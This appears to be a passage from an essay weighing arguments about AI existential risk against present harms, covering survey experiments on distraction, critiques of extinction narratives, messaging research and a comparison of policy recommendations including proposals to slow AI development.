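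*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those effects were, or how serious they would be.

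Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
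|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

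Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people forget present harms, but weak evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the evidence also leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

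Swoboda and colleagues examine critics' claim that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI and lets technology executives dominate the debate. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI training in 2023, so they are not impartial, but the point about ChatGPT doesn't depend on their impartiality.

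In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies. They reason that the companies' profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't, and that the companies can present themselves as responsible in the meantime. This may well explain why some executives are keen to talk about extinction, but it doesn't show that the risk is unfounded. Companies that sell smoke alarms also gain from the fear of fire, which is a real danger. Nor does the worry always suit AI companies. A Californian bill based on it, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on them.

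Müller and Spielkamp have a better objection to the way some people calculate priorities. Suppose that 10¹⁵ people might live in the future. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would then save 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶, or a billion, expected lives, which is more than any hospital could save. They reply that such probabilities are only experts' opinions about something that has never happened, and that the moral worth of people alive now is not a quantity that larger numbers can outweigh. They are right that multiplication cannot determine what to value, just as the hospital's calculation could not determine its own utilities. But concern about extinction does not depend on counting future people, because a 1% chance of killing the eight billion alive today would be alarming enough.

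Calling AI an existential risk may also be a poor way to persuade people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern, and that a test with 1,063 people supports this. Someone who believes that AI could end humanity might therefore have a practical reason to talk about these subjects instead.

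### What each position recommends

| Position | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| Flourishing argument | Limit what people hand over to machines, and keep them practised in judging for themselves |
| Optimiser argument | Technical work on safer goals and on systems that accept correction |
| Tool argument | Hold developers and users responsible, and prevent misuse |
| Kasirzadeh | International control of the most advanced AI, and many separate bodies watching how smaller harms combine |
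| Kulveit and colleagues | Measure human influence, limit AI's share of it, strengthen human control, and study how to keep whole societies serving people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Make society better at limiting harm and recovering from it |
| Müller and Spielkamp | Assess effects on people's rights, and hold companies accountable |

Some of these recommendations conflict. Kasirzadeh compares the control of advanced AI to the control of nuclear weapons, and control of that kind would leave the technology with a few actors. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such policies because they concentrate power, and the fears of Kulveit and colleagues include a government with sole control of powerful AI. Technical safety work does not solve the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a perfectly obedient AI could still replace the nurses. But limits on delegation could deprive patients of a correct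 diagnosis that a machine would have made.

The positions are closer on practical measures than on the word "existential". Suppose a law required every hospital to be able to run its emergency department for a week without AI. Staff would have to keep their skills and make their own decisions, which proponents of the flourishing argument should welcome. Managers could switch off a system that was pursuing the wrong goal, and a cyberattack would do less damage. The hospital would also still need its nurses. Müller and Spielkamp even describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, which leads to an inability to deal with existential threats, much like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

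People on more than one side also support a slower pace. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Executives whose companies are ahead may have commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down. LeCun, who regards an AI takeover as science fiction, has little reason to support a slowdown.

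More time would help with several of these dangers. Engineers could find faults before systems became harder to correct, and voters could object while employers still needed their labor. A hospital could discover what its staff had stopped noticing before everyone who remembered it had retired. But delay would harm patients who might have benefited from faster progress, so how much to slow down would still be a matter of judgment.
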